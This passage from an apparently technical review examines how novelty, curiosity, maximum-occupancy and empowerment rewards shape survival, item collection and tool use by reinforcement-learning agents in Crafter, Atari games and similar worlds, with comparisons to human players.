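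Points can cause the same problem without any resetting. If the return from the game's score continued past "game over", an agent could collect points near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. Burda and colleagues therefore let the novelty return continue past death but stop the score return there.

Death itself may also be new to the agent. In one charted episode of Montezuma's Revenge, four of the peaks in the RND reward coincided with lost lives. People can be curious about death too. When Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) recorded what people said while playing a slightly simplified version of Crafter for *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, one player wondered aloud about finding out what happens after dying.

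After dying in Crafter, the player starts again with an empty inventory in a new, randomly generated world. Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge restart from a familiar screen, but whether a new Crafter world is familiar depends on how the reward measures novelty.

Suppose an agent with the 1/√n bonus has made a stone pickaxe. If the reward distinguishes only what the agent is facing and carrying, the agent may have faced a tree 10,000 times with an empty inventory but only four times with the pickaxe. Facing a tree then gives 0.01 without the pickaxe and 0.5 with it, so an agent that dies and loses the pickaxe gives up much of its reward. If the reward also distinguishes the exact layout of the map, every screen in a new world could give 1, and dying would increase the agent's reward. Agents that learn from images fall somewhere between these two cases, because new maps contain new arrangements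 of familiar grass, trees and water.

### Survival in Crafter

Hafner's RND and Plan2Explore agents are a test of this, because both used a return that continues past death. If they survived longer than a random agent, the exploration reward would be a more likely cause than an end-of-episode signal. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each player did each of four things related to survival. DreamerV2 trained on the task reward, which includes a small reward for health. The last column comes from 100 games played by five people who had instructions and several hours of practice.

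| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2, with task reward | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 93.6% | 7.8% | 47.8% | 92.8% | 73.0% |
| Collect drink | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Eat cow | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 17.1% | 89.0% |
| Defeat zombie | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 53.1% | 84.0% |

The exploring agents drank far more often than the random agent but hardly ever ate. Hafner suggests that Plan2Explore looks for food and defeats monsters more often to survive longer. However, it ate a cow in only three more episodes per 1,000 than the random agent, so the extra food cannot have lengthened its average life much. Drinking could have had a larger effect, but a player that drinks and never eats still starves.

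The large fall in waking up is harder to interpret. Sleep restores rest, but a player asleep in the open is an easy target for zombies. An agent that usually dies before its rest runs out would lose little by never sleeping.

These percentages also depend on how long the episodes lasted, which Hafner does not report. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 50,000 chance of eating a cow at every step. It will eat a cow in about 0.4% of 200-step episodes and about 0.8% of 400-step episodes. If the percentage doubles, the agent could be looking for food more often, or it could be behaving as before and living twice as long.

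The health rewards add up to −0.9 in every episode that ends in death, however long it lasted, because a player starts with nine health points and dies with none. RND's lower return at the end of training, 0.7 points against 2.1 for the random agent, therefore does not show that RND died sooner than the random agent either.

Much of the 1.4-point gap between the random agent and RND may come from sleep. Waking up is worth one point, and over all of training the random agent earned it in 86 more episodes per 100 than RND did. If the difference was similar at the end of training, it would account for about 0.86 points of the gap.

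Lidayan and colleagues also trained exploring agents in Crafter, but they compare achievements and map coverage, not survival times. Their data allow a rough estimate of how long human players survived. Players took about 500 steps in 100 seconds and had up to 20 minutes, or about 6,000 steps. They played between 5 and 28 episodes each, so anyone who used the full time averaged roughly 200 to 1,200 steps per life. Without similar figures for the agents, the Crafter results do not show whether a reward for exploring makes an agent live longer. Researchers could find out by publishing the length of every episode, which the game can easily record.

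DreamerV2 survived more deliberately in Crafter after training with the task reward for 50 million steps. It learned to spend the night in caves, dig shelters and close the entrances with stones. It sometimes also planted saplings, defended them from monsters and ate the fruit.

### Playing with skulls and laser gates

An exploring agent can also seek out danger without seeking death. Burda and colleagues found that once their RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Its behavior in Pitfall! was similar.

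They suggest that these situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had rarely encountered them. In the charted episode, the reward also peaked when the agent narrowly escaped enemies. An agent that practises jumping over a skull sees unusual screens and, if it jumps well, survives to see more.

Jumping is worth the risk if it earns enough extra reward over safe play to cover the average loss from dying. If the agent loses 35.5 reward when a jump fails, and one jump in 100 fails, the average loss is about 0.36 per jump, so each jump must earn at least that much extra. If the agent lost the full 100 by dying, each jump would have to earn an extra 1.

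This agent also trained on the score, and the return from the score did stop at "game over", so it had a reason to stay alive while there were still points to collect. Once it had collected them, it had little left to lose by dying, which may be why it started playing dangerously then.

### The maximum occupancy principle

In all these cases, survival depends on what happens to be new. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, give agents a more lasting reason to live. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent maximizes the variety of its future actions and of the states that follow them:

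V(s) = E [ Σ γᵗ ( αH(A | sₜ) + βH(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

Here, H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at time t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the uncertainty about the next state after that choice. α and β weight the two terms. Unlike a novelty bonus, this reward does not fade with experience. An agent that can still choose freely among nine moves receives the same reward for doing so on its millionth step as on its first.

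Unless they state otherwise, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0, so the agent is rewarded only for the entropy of its actions. Choosing evenly among nine moves gives ln 9 ≈ 2.2 per step, or a discounted total of about 220 if the agent never dies and γ = 0.99. They model death as a state in which the agent can only stay put forever. With one possible action, the entropy is ln 1 = 0, so an agent that dies loses all future return. Some theorems about power-seeking similarly treat shutdown as a state with no further options.

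The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(γV), where V is the average value of the states that the action leads to. If an agent has two actions and both lead to states worth 10, it chooses each half the time. If one leads to death, which is worth 0, the agent chooses it only about once in 20,000 times, since exp(0.99 × 10) ≈ 20,000 when γ = 0.99. The agent therefore wanders randomly in safe places, but its behaviour is almost fixed near death.

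In the first experiment, an agent moved through four rooms with a small food source in each. It lost one unit of energy per step and died when it had none left. It visited all four rooms, but when its energy was low it went almost straight to food. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, and a random agent died before seeing much of the world.

The second experiment put a variety-seeking mouse in a small world with a cat, a safe home and one food source. The mouse often lured the cat round an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded with 1 per step for being alive went clockwise in up to 90% of cases. The variety-seeking mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked capture to reach the food when it was close to starving.

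Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues calculated the best policy for these agents from the rules of each small world, so the agents did not discover the dangers by trial and error. But they trained a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning, and it learned to stay upright and walk. When they added a food source, the robot went there first and wandered off afterwards.

The experiments also do not show that agents seeking variety live longer than agents seeking survival. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added random actions to the reward-seeking agents until they lived about as long as the others, so that their behaviour could be compared. In a cart-and-pole balancing task, giving weight to uncertain outcomes (β above 0) drew the agent to the unpredictable half of the track and, in some settings, considerably shortened its life.

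In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), an agent moves around a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and it must visit a source to find out whether it has food. Each meal adds 15 units of energy, and the agent's energy is capped at 30. The maximum-occupancy agent moved freely and often switched between the two sources when it had more than about 15 units, and headed for food when it had less.

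They compared the maximum-occupancy agent with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents seek information and have built-in preferences about which states to be in. Here the only preference was to avoid running out of energy. With settings that gave the two agents similar lifespans, the maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps and the active-inference agent 3.8 times. Other settings made the active-inference agent live longer, but it then stayed close to one source. An empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it planned only five steps ahead and the corners are eight steps apart.

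Kiefer objects that the survival instinct in such agents comes from how the researchers model death. In a more realistic model, death would break down the boundary between the agent and its environment and so increase entropy. An agent that seeks entropy should then seek death, unless the model already separates the agent from its environment. With β = 0, a decaying body adds nothing to the reward, because only the agent's own choices count. But counting only those choices already assumes the separation, which supports Kiefer's point.

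In Crafter, all 17 actions are always available, although many have no effect without the right materials. If an agent maximizes only the entropy of its actions and its return continues into the next life, it can get the maximum of ln 17 per step by choosing actions uniformly at random, so neither death nor the lack of a pickaxe reduces its return. If death ends the return, the agent has a reason to find food and shelter. It would also need a reward that counts only actions with an effect, or one that counts the new states a pickaxe makes possible, to have a reason to make a pickaxe beyond its use for survival.

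## How the state description and the game's design decide what gets collected

The state description, meaning the features from which the agent computes its reward, determines whether making a pickaxe counts as reaching a new state. Two agents can use the same reward formula in the same game and still value a pickaxe differently if only one of them has features that register the inventory. The game's designer also influences what agents collect by deciding what a pickaxe gives access to, how much carrying it hinders the agent, and whether anyone else in the game wants it.

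### The inventory in Crafter's picture

Hafner gives the agent a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. It shows 63 cells of the map, extending four cells to either side of the player and three cells up and down. A pickup changes the inventory below the map, and the change stays visible until the player uses the item.

Picking up an item changes little of the image, though. If an inventory icon is the same size as a map cell, it covers about 7 by 7 pixels, or 1.2% of the image. A step to the side reveals a column of seven cells, which covers seven times as many pixels and which the agent may never have seen. A count bonus that treats every distinct image as a separate state still gives the full reward for the pickup, but a reward for errors in predicting pixels may be larger for the step.

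Learned features can give a tool's inventory icon more weight. Pathak and colleagues learn features by training a network to identify which action the agent took between two images. In Crafter, a finished tool goes straight into the inventory, so a new icon is the main visible sign that the player has made a pickaxe, and the network can hardly recognize that action without reading the inventory. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player takes a key by moving into it. The network can identify the action from the movement alone, so training does less to make the features represent the key.

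Such a network also needs examples, and random play hardly ever produces a pickaxe, so the features may not represent pickaxes until the agent has made many by luck.

### Four sets of features

Burda and colleagues studied prediction-error curiosity without the game score and compared four sets of features. They wanted features that are compact (few, with no irrelevant detail), sufficient (nothing important is missing) and stable (unchanged during training). The autoencoder in the table is a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from that list. Inverse-dynamics features are the kind Pathak and colleagues use.

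| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable | Result without the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes | Poor in every game compared |
| Random network | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Beat random play in 70% of 48 Atari games |
| Autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No | No better than random or inverse-dynamics features, and somewhat unstable |
| Inverse dynamics | Yes | Maybe | No | Beat random play in 75% of 48 Atari games |

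Sufficiency matters most for collecting, but it is not enough on its own. The pixel agents did badly even though raw pixels contain everything on the screen, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction errors.

Random and inverse-dynamics features performed about equally well. The inverse-dynamics agent scored higher in 55% of the games, or about 26 of 48, when two equally good methods would average 24 wins each. The difference was clearer when Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then moved them to new levels, still without a task reward. Both kinds of features helped on a level with the same daytime colours, but only the inverse-dynamics features helped on a level with night colours.

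These experiments measured scores and progress through levels, so they do not show which features made agents pick up more items. Those features could differ between games, as the comparison of Crafter's pickaxes with Montezuma's keys suggests.

### A television with a remote control

Other unpredictable parts of the state description can also draw the agent away from items. If an agent with prediction-error curiosity has a perfect model of its world, a predictable event gives no reward, and a random event gives an average reward equal to its entropy. A television that jumps to one of 32 equally likely channels at every press would give log₂ 32 = 5 bits each time, however often the agent pressed the button, while picking up a familiar key would give 0.

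Burda and colleagues saw no sign of this noisy-TV problem in their games, so they set out to create it in a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the agent started in the room farthest from a goal. An agent whose only reward was 1 for reaching the goal never found it. With curiosity added, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random.

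The television drastically slowed learning with both random and inverse-dynamics features, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. Inverse-dynamics features can filter out leaves in the wind, but they filter out the television less effectively when the agent has a remote control. A change of channel reveals that the agent pressed the button, so training encourages the network to encode the picture.

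These agents also had the goal reward as an incentive to leave the television. An agent without a task reward would have only the novelty of the other rooms, which fades as it explores them.

Crafter contains milder versions of the same trap. According to Hafner, cows move at random, and the agent's view becomes noisy at night. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could therefore earn some reward by standing near cows, and slightly more by staying there at night. Agents using RND or Plan2Explore should be less drawn to cows, since neither method directly rewards errors in predicting their movements. Still, time spent on any such source of novelty leaves an agent less time to collect wood.

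### Go-Explore's cells

The state description in *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) is unusually easy to inspect because its designers specify exactly which states count as different. The program groups similar game states into cells and keeps an archive with one route to each cell. It picks a cell from the archive, restores the game to that point, takes random actions for up to 100 decisions and adds any new cells it reaches. If it finds a second route to a known cell, it keeps the one with the higher score, or the shorter one if the scores are equal.

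Suppose a cell records only the player's location. The program reaches the spot outside a locked door without the key after 60 decisions, and later reaches it with the key after 140. Both visits fall into the same cell, so the archive can keep only one. In Montezuma's Revenge it keeps the visit with the key, but only because taking a key earns 100 points. Without the score, it would keep the shorter visit, without the key. If the cell also records which keys the player holds, the two visits fall into different cells and the archive keeps both.

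Ecoffet and colleagues tried two kinds of cell. One was the screen shrunk to an 11-by-8 grid of grey blocks with about eight shades. The other used facts about the game, which in Montezuma's Revenge were the player's position, room and level, and the rooms where the player had found the keys it was holding. In Pitfall!, they were only the position and room.

| Average result of the search | Shrunken screen | Facts about the game |
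|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge: rooms found | 35 | 238 |
| Montezuma's Revenge: frames to finish the first level | 640 million | 58 million |
| Pitfall!: rooms found | 22 | 255 (all) |
| Pitfall!: best score | 0 | 70,264 |

The 640 million figure excludes the 43% of runs that never finished the first level. The search that used facts about the game also found its rooms in about half as many frames.

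Much of the gain in Montezuma's Revenge may have come from recording position and room rather than keys. In Pitfall!, the cells don't include keys, and the number of rooms still rose more than tenfold. To measure what the keys contribute, researchers would have to remove them from the cells and change nothing else.

The Pitfall! scores are more informative about collecting because points come only from treasures. When the shrunken screen served as the state description, the search found no treasures. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to Pitfall! having many places that look nearly identical but call for different actions, which the shrunken screen lumps together. When the description used the agent's position and room instead, the search found treasures worth more than half of the maximum score of 112,000. The description did not include treasures, so the agent reached them by covering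 the map more fully. The search kept higher-scoring routes, which preserved these finds, and scores continued to rise for about a billion frames after it stopped finding new rooms.

A later version went further and rewarded holding keys outright. In Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), *First return, then explore*, the chance of picking a cell in Montezuma's Revenge depends partly on

W = (2 − h)/10 + k,

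where h is the number of neighbouring cells to the left and right that are already in the archive. The term k is 1 for the cell with the most keys at its location and 0 for the others. A cell with no known neighbours gets 0.2 from the first term, whereas the cell with the most keys gets 1 from the second. The program therefore prefers to set out with as many keys as possible. It did not learn this preference. The researchers wrote it into the search.

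The same paper shows that an agent may not learn to pick up objects even when the state description records whether it is holding one. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a shelf. The cells recorded the gripper's position, whether it was touching or grasping the object, and whether the object was on the target shelf. Go-Explore soon found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves. A second agent, which received a count bonus for the same cells, was rewarded for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, despite training for 50 times as many frames. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to the agent's random actions, which it needs for exploring but which disrupt the precise movements required to get back to the object.

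### Counting boxes in hide-and-seek

Adding variables to the description can also make agents handle objects less. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes teams of agents that learned hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps, using a reward for hiding or seeking. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents in the same world with a count bonus. OpenAI's article about the project, *Emergent tool use*, calls the state representation the main choice in setting up such a bonus.

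The agents moved the boxes most when the bonus counted only the boxes' positions, and they moved them less as the researchers added more variables to the count.

For example, in a room of 100 squares with one agent and one box, a bonus that counts only the box's position gives no reward for walking, so the agent has to push the box to reach a new state. If the bonus also counts the agent's position, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 states, and the agent can visit 99 of them without touching the box. A perfect explorer would still push the box, because the other 9,801 states require it. A learning agent gets plenty of reward from walking around first, and may be slow to discover that pushing leads to more. Counting directions and speeds as well would add more states the agent can reach without touching the box.

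In the key-and-pebbles example, the effect was the opposite: adding the inventory to the description made items more attractive. In both cases, an agent handles objects more when they account for a larger share of the new states it can reach. Widening the description can therefore increase or reduce how much the agent handles objects, depending on what else it adds.

Mohamed and colleagues made a similar choice in their 2026 experiments with simulated robots. They trained two versions of C-TeC, their agent that seeks unpredictable futures. The first version's reward depended on the robot's whole future state, including joint angles and speeds, while the second's depended only on the variables they cared about, such as the future position of a cube that a robot arm could pick up. Both versions reached more positions than RND, prediction-error curiosity and APT. The researchers accurately describe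 the narrower version as adding prior knowledge, since someone has to know in advance that the cube is the interesting part.

The same method would allow a direct test in Craftax-Classic, where the inventory is a separate part of the agent's input. Researchers could keep the inventory in the policy's input but remove it from the future states that determine the reward. If the agent still made about as many pickaxes, it would be making them for the materials and places they give access to. If it stopped, the inventory change may have been the only thing rewarding it for making pickaxes, or it may have needed the small rewards from inventory changes to get as far as the first stone. Including the inventory in those future states for the first half of training and removing it for the second would help to distinguish these explanations.

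### What the scores in 48 Atari games show

The state description cannot explain everything, because agents with quite different features did well in the same games. Inverse-dynamics agents outscored random play in 36 of the 48 Atari games that Burda and colleagues tested, and random-feature agents did so in about 34. For most of training, the shares of games were slightly lower, at 71% and 67%. If curiosity made no difference to the score, an agent would beat random play in about 24 games, and its chance of reaching 36 would be less than one in a thousand.

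None of these agents received the score, so something in the games must connect novelty with points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers create this connection by putting new scenes and challenges where the player is supposed to go next, so a player who follows the novelty makes progress.

This explanation fits Super Mario Bros. particularly well because almost everything new in the game lies farther along the route to the end. A curious agent with a large amount of parallel training reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

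The exceptions are also consistent with this. Burda and colleagues report that the curious agents did worse than random play in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In Atlantis the player uses fixed guns to defend a city, and Ice Hockey is played on a single rink. Neither game rewards a player for reaching new places. However, Burda and colleagues note that such failures may occur because the score has little to do with exploring or because the agent explored badly, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

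Pong shows that an agent can keep finding novelty in a game without scoring more points. The curious agent's games got longer while its score levelled off, which Burda and colleagues take as a sign that it was maximizing the number of bounces. It had learned to play Pong in a sense, but it was not particularly trying to win.

The argument from game design is plausible but untested, since every game in the study had a human designer. It also concerns points, and many Atari games award points for shooting or surviving rather than for collecting. If it is right, it also applies to the keys in Montezuma's Revenge and the tools in Crafter. Hafner made some of Crafter's achievements depend on others to test how deeply an agent explores. An agent that follows novelty through either game will end up collecting items, partly because of how the game was designed.

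### What the games make easy

Four features of these worlds favour collecting, and researchers could change each of them to see how much it contributes.

Hafner's description of Crafter mentions no weight, upkeep or other penalty for a full inventory, so an agent has no reason to refuse anything it comes across. If carrying a pickaxe made the player lose one step in ten, an agent that gets a reward of 1 per step without the pickaxe should carry it only if it raises the reward to more than 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 per remaining step. With γ = 0.99, the lost steps are worth about 10 in discounted reward, so a one-off reward of 1 for a new icon would not make up for them. An agent that still kept its pickaxe but left spare stones on the ground would be choosing items for their use. Agents never have to make this choice in the present games, so it cannot be observed there.

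Most of Crafter's materials are also used in recipes that help the player obtain another material, so an agent that picks things up at random is likely to hold something useful. By contrast, Forestier and colleagues' Minecraft arena included a useless shovel.

In Crafter, the player makes a wood sword at the same table and from the same material as a wood pickaxe. The sword helps in fights, but only the pickaxe gives access to new materials and the rest of the technology tree. In Hafner's results, RND and Plan2Explore made the two tools about equally often, while DreamerV2, which trained on the task reward, made the pickaxe about one and a half times as often as the sword.

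This is some of the most direct evidence on whether these agents made tools for what the tools let them do, and it suggests that they did not. But the agents hardly ever mined anything, so they had little chance to learn how the tools differ. A better test would train agents until they mine regularly, and would shuffle the recipes between runs so that sometimes the sword mines stone and the pickaxe is the decoy. If agents learned to favour whichever tool mines stone, they would be responding to what it lets them do rather than to its picture or its place in the list of actions.

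The player in Crafter faces monsters but has no rival for items such as iron. In the hide-and-seek game of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, hiders learned to lock ramps away so that the seekers could not use them. Keeping a tool from an opponent is a reason to control it without using it, and that reason does not exist in a single-player game. The hide-and-seek agents were rewarded for beating the other team, so the result does not show that agents exploring without a task reward would do the same.

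However, in the one contest between curious players, a game of Pong run by Burda and colleagues, the two sides kept the ball in play for longer and longer. Some rallies lasted until the game software failed and began to cycle through background colours at random. Both sides gained from an unusual rally, so they had no reason to end it. They also shared part of one network, and Pong contains nothing to own. A harder test would put several separate exploring agents in a world with fewer keys than players. If losing a key to another player meant losing access to the rooms behind a door, an agent would have a reason to take the key early and perhaps to keep it.

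Finally, the way results are recorded favours collecting. Of Crafter's 22 achievements, six are for collecting materials and six for making tools, so 12 record an item being added to the inventory. Another three are for eating and drinking. No achievement records how far an agent has walked, which caves it has seen or what it has given up. An agent that tries a bit of everything will therefore look like a collector in the results, even if most of its new experiences did not involve items.

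The published achievement success rates also don't show how much an agent stockpiles, because an episode counts the same whether the agent gathers wood once or fifty times. Researchers could plot the game's inventory counts to see whether an exploring agent keeps gathering wood after it has crafted every tool it can from wood.

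## Whether wider coverage goes with more control: two comparisons with human players

Achievement counts record what an agent has done, but the idea that exploring agents gain options is about how much an agent could still do. Two research groups have used empowerment, which measures this, to compare exploring agents with human players. Both found that players who covered more states also tended to score higher on empowerment, but much of this agreement comes from how the groups set up their measures.

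### Counting options instead of visits

Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what follows. For a single action in state s, it is

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s),

where A is the action, S′ is the next state, and I is their mutual information, meaning how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions. In a world without chance, E(s) is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. On an open grid, four moves lead to four different cells, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a dead end, three of the moves leave the agent where it is, so there are only two outcomes, or 1 bit.

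*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as a measure of the options that are available and visible to an organism. State coverage, by contrast, measures where an agent has already been. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) points out that empowerment gives an agent a reason to prefer some states even when it has nothing new to learn. For example, having a key lets an agent open a locked door, however many times it has been there before.

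The two measures can also diverge when an agent collects things. In the pebble example, suppose the inventory counts as part of the state and the agent can't put pebbles down. Picking up the fourth and last pebble adds to its coverage but lowers its empowerment at the pile, because it can no longer choose whether to take another. Similarly, the button on the 32-channel television gives only about 0.9 bits of empowerment, compared with 5 bits of surprise, because the agent controls whether the channel changes but not which channel appears.

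*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes being in control from exerting control. An agent with four useful moves has a potential empowerment of 2 bits whatever it does. Its realized empowerment is 2 bits if it chooses evenly among the four moves and 0 if it always makes the same one. The two comparisons with human players used different versions of empowerment, so their figures do not measure the same thing.

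### An agent that seeks options

Salge and colleagues tested an agent that pursues empowerment directly in a small block world inspired by Minecraft. For each possible action, the agent simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different locations where they ended. It then took the action with the highest count. The agent could carry one block, but the count did not include what it was carrying, so taking a block raised the count only if it helped the agent reach more locations.

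How the agent used blocks depended on how it could move. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug up earth and built staircases. A flying agent usually dug up blocks and destroyed them, because they were only in its way. An agent that couldn't climb usually left the world as it was. When a stream of lava divided the world, the climbing agent picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed to the larger side. It also avoided dying, which would have reduced its empowerment to zero.

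This is clearer evidence of an agent collecting things in order to use them than any result from agents that seek coverage. But the researchers gave the agent an exact model of the world, so it never had to discover what blocks could do.

### Recorded play in three Atari games and Minecraft

Matusch and colleagues recorded agents playing and then calculated the entropy and empowerment of their play. None of the agents was trained to seek empowerment. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and the submarine game Seaquest, they recorded seven agents for 100 million frames each. One did nothing, one acted at random and one trained on the score. The other four used RND or the curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues, each with and without the score. In Minecraft, they left out the two agents that used Pathak's method.

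To make the calculations manageable, the researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels. They then measured the entropy of the images each agent saw, its realized empowerment over one step, and its information gain, an estimate of how much its experience revealed about the game's rules. To measure each agent's similarity to human players, they took all the distinct images that either had seen and calculated the share that both had seen.

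The table shows the correlations, where 1 means two measures rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

| Correlation between | All | Breakout | Seaquest | Montezuma's Revenge | Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and task reward | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Information gain and task reward | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
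| Empowerment and task reward | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Entropy and human similarity | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Information gain and human similarity | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Empowerment and human similarity | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Entropy and empowerment | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| *Number of data points* | 26 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

In the combined data, all three measures correlate more strongly with human similarity than with task reward, and entropy correlates with empowerment. The correlations for single games vary widely and are based on very few agents. Matusch and colleagues say these single-game results are not statistically significant and include them only for exploratory analysis.

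The do-nothing agent strongly affects these figures because it had the lowest entropy in every game and, since it always takes the same action, zero realized empowerment by definition. If we leave it out and recalculate from the published values, the correlation between entropy and empowerment falls to −0.29 in Breakout, −0.81 in Seaquest, 0.43 in Montezuma's Revenge and −0.82 in Minecraft. Among the remaining agents, wider coverage went with less empowerment in three of the four games. Six agents, or four in Minecraft, are too few to establish a negative relationship, but these results offer little support for a positive one.

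The correlation of 0.98 between entropy and task reward in Minecraft mostly reflects the difference between the do-nothing agent and the other four agents. The do-nothing agent earned no reward, while the other four earned almost identical rewards.

The correlation between entropy and human similarity holds up better. Without the do-nothing agent, it is still about 0.80 in Breakout and 0.62 in Seaquest, but drops to about 0.05 in Montezuma's Revenge. Similarity was low throughout. Even the most human-like agents shared only 3.5% of images with human players in Breakout and 1.2% in Montezuma's Revenge.

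Montezuma's Revenge also shows that this version of empowerment has little to do with collecting keys. The curiosity agent without the score had the highest empowerment, at 0.38 bits, but its score rounded to zero. The RND agent with the score earned by far the most points, but its empowerment was 0.20 bits, barely above the random agent's 0.19.

One reason is that the measure covers only the next step, while a key usually makes a difference much later. Another is that realized empowerment depends on how much the agent varies its actions. An agent that has learned to carry the key straight to the door chooses nearly the same action whenever it is in the same place, so it scores low even if the key has given it more options.

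### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

Lidayan and colleagues used potential empowerment, which is closer to having options. They analysed how 26 children and 24 adults played their simplified version of Crafter. The players watched a short video about the controls but received no goal and saw no score.

The researchers compared the human players with agents that trained for one million steps, using 13 random seeds for each type. One type was APT, which seeks high entropy. Another was NovelD, which uses RND to measure novelty and gives a large reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar states. A third trained on a task reward for achievements and health, and a random agent was the baseline. The analysis used 25 episodes from each agent, spread evenly over its training.

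New maps would make almost every Crafter screen unique, so Lidayan and colleagues described each state only by the type of cell the player was facing, the inventory and any increase in health, food, water or energy. They left out movements to concentrate on attempts to change the environment. They then calculated the entropy of these states and the sum of their one-step empowerment.

Among both children and adults, players who unlocked more achievements tended to have higher entropy and higher total empowerment. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements. In every group, including the agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be a better guide early in exploration and control later.

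But the two formulas could produce the same curves without any change in what players were doing. Suppose a player has visited 1,000 states equally often, and each has an empowerment of 1 bit. If the player then visits another 1,000 states like these equally often, entropy rises only from about 10 bits to 11, while total empowerment doubles from 1,000 bits to 2,000, even though no single state gives the player more control than before. This difference in growth would also explain why empowerment rose more steeply among players with high entropy.

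The researchers also assumed that an untried action could lead to any state with equal probability, which adds to this effect. Taken literally, the formula then gives nearly 1 bit to a state in which the player has tried only one action, even if that action did nothing. As with the television, this is because one known outcome differs from a random one. The total therefore partly counts how many states the player has visited. Average empowerment per state would be a better test of whether players moved towards states with more options.

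### Why collecting raises both measures

The simplified state description also ties entropy and empowerment to collecting. As with the pebbles, a player can raise entropy by picking up more wood without making anything. Total empowerment can also grow, because it is summed over more states.

Crafter's achievements also favour collecting, so a player who collects more will tend to score higher on achievements, entropy and empowerment. The way these are measured therefore almost guarantees a positive correlation among them. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are sensitive to the state description. They have published the play data, so other researchers could remove the inventory from the description and check whether the correlations remain.

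APT's results show that coverage also depends on whether the agent or the researchers define the states. Lidayan and colleagues were surprised that APT scored below the other trained agents on all three measures, including entropy, which it is trained to increase. A likely reason is that APT measures variety with its own learned features. Its input included the surrounding terrain, so new landscapes could increase the variety it measured even if its inventory stayed the same, but would barely change the researchers' description of its state.

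NovelD, which had no task reward, did about as well as the agent with the task reward on both entropy and empowerment, and both agents had higher empowerment than the children. Although the two agents had similar total empowerment, the one with the task reward made more progress through the game, doing better on most measures of exploration, which mainly count achievements.

### What human players already know

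Many of the human players also probably knew what a pickaxe was for, an advantage that reward-free agents lack. In Lidayan and colleagues' experiment, 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before.

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) shows how much such knowledge can matter. The researchers studied 29,493 people playing Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements to make new ones. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of further elements it can lead to. "Human" leads to 83, for example, and "alien" to only one. Players were more likely to use a new element straight away if it had high empowerment. This preference disappeared in an experiment with a version of the game that lacked recognizable meanings.

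A reward-free agent in Crafter is in much the same position as the players of that version, so the link between empowerment and achievements in people may not hold for the agent.

### From correlation to cause

Even a strong correlation would not show that seeking coverage gives an agent more control, because skill or longer survival could raise both. A player who survives longer has more time to see new states and build tools. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change the reward while keeping the learning method and the game the same, then measure potential empowerment.

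*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) trains agents on novelty, information gain or empowerment. Agents trained on information gain explored more thoroughly than those trained on novelty. The paper notes that an agent needs a model of what its actions do before it can calculate empowerment, and that information gain is meant to improve this model.

### Measuring what a tool makes possible

Empowerment can also measure the value of a particular tool. *Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Rasheed, Polani and colleagues, does this in small grid worlds based on NetHack. It defines object empowerment as the logarithm of the number of different states an agent can put an object into by using a tool.

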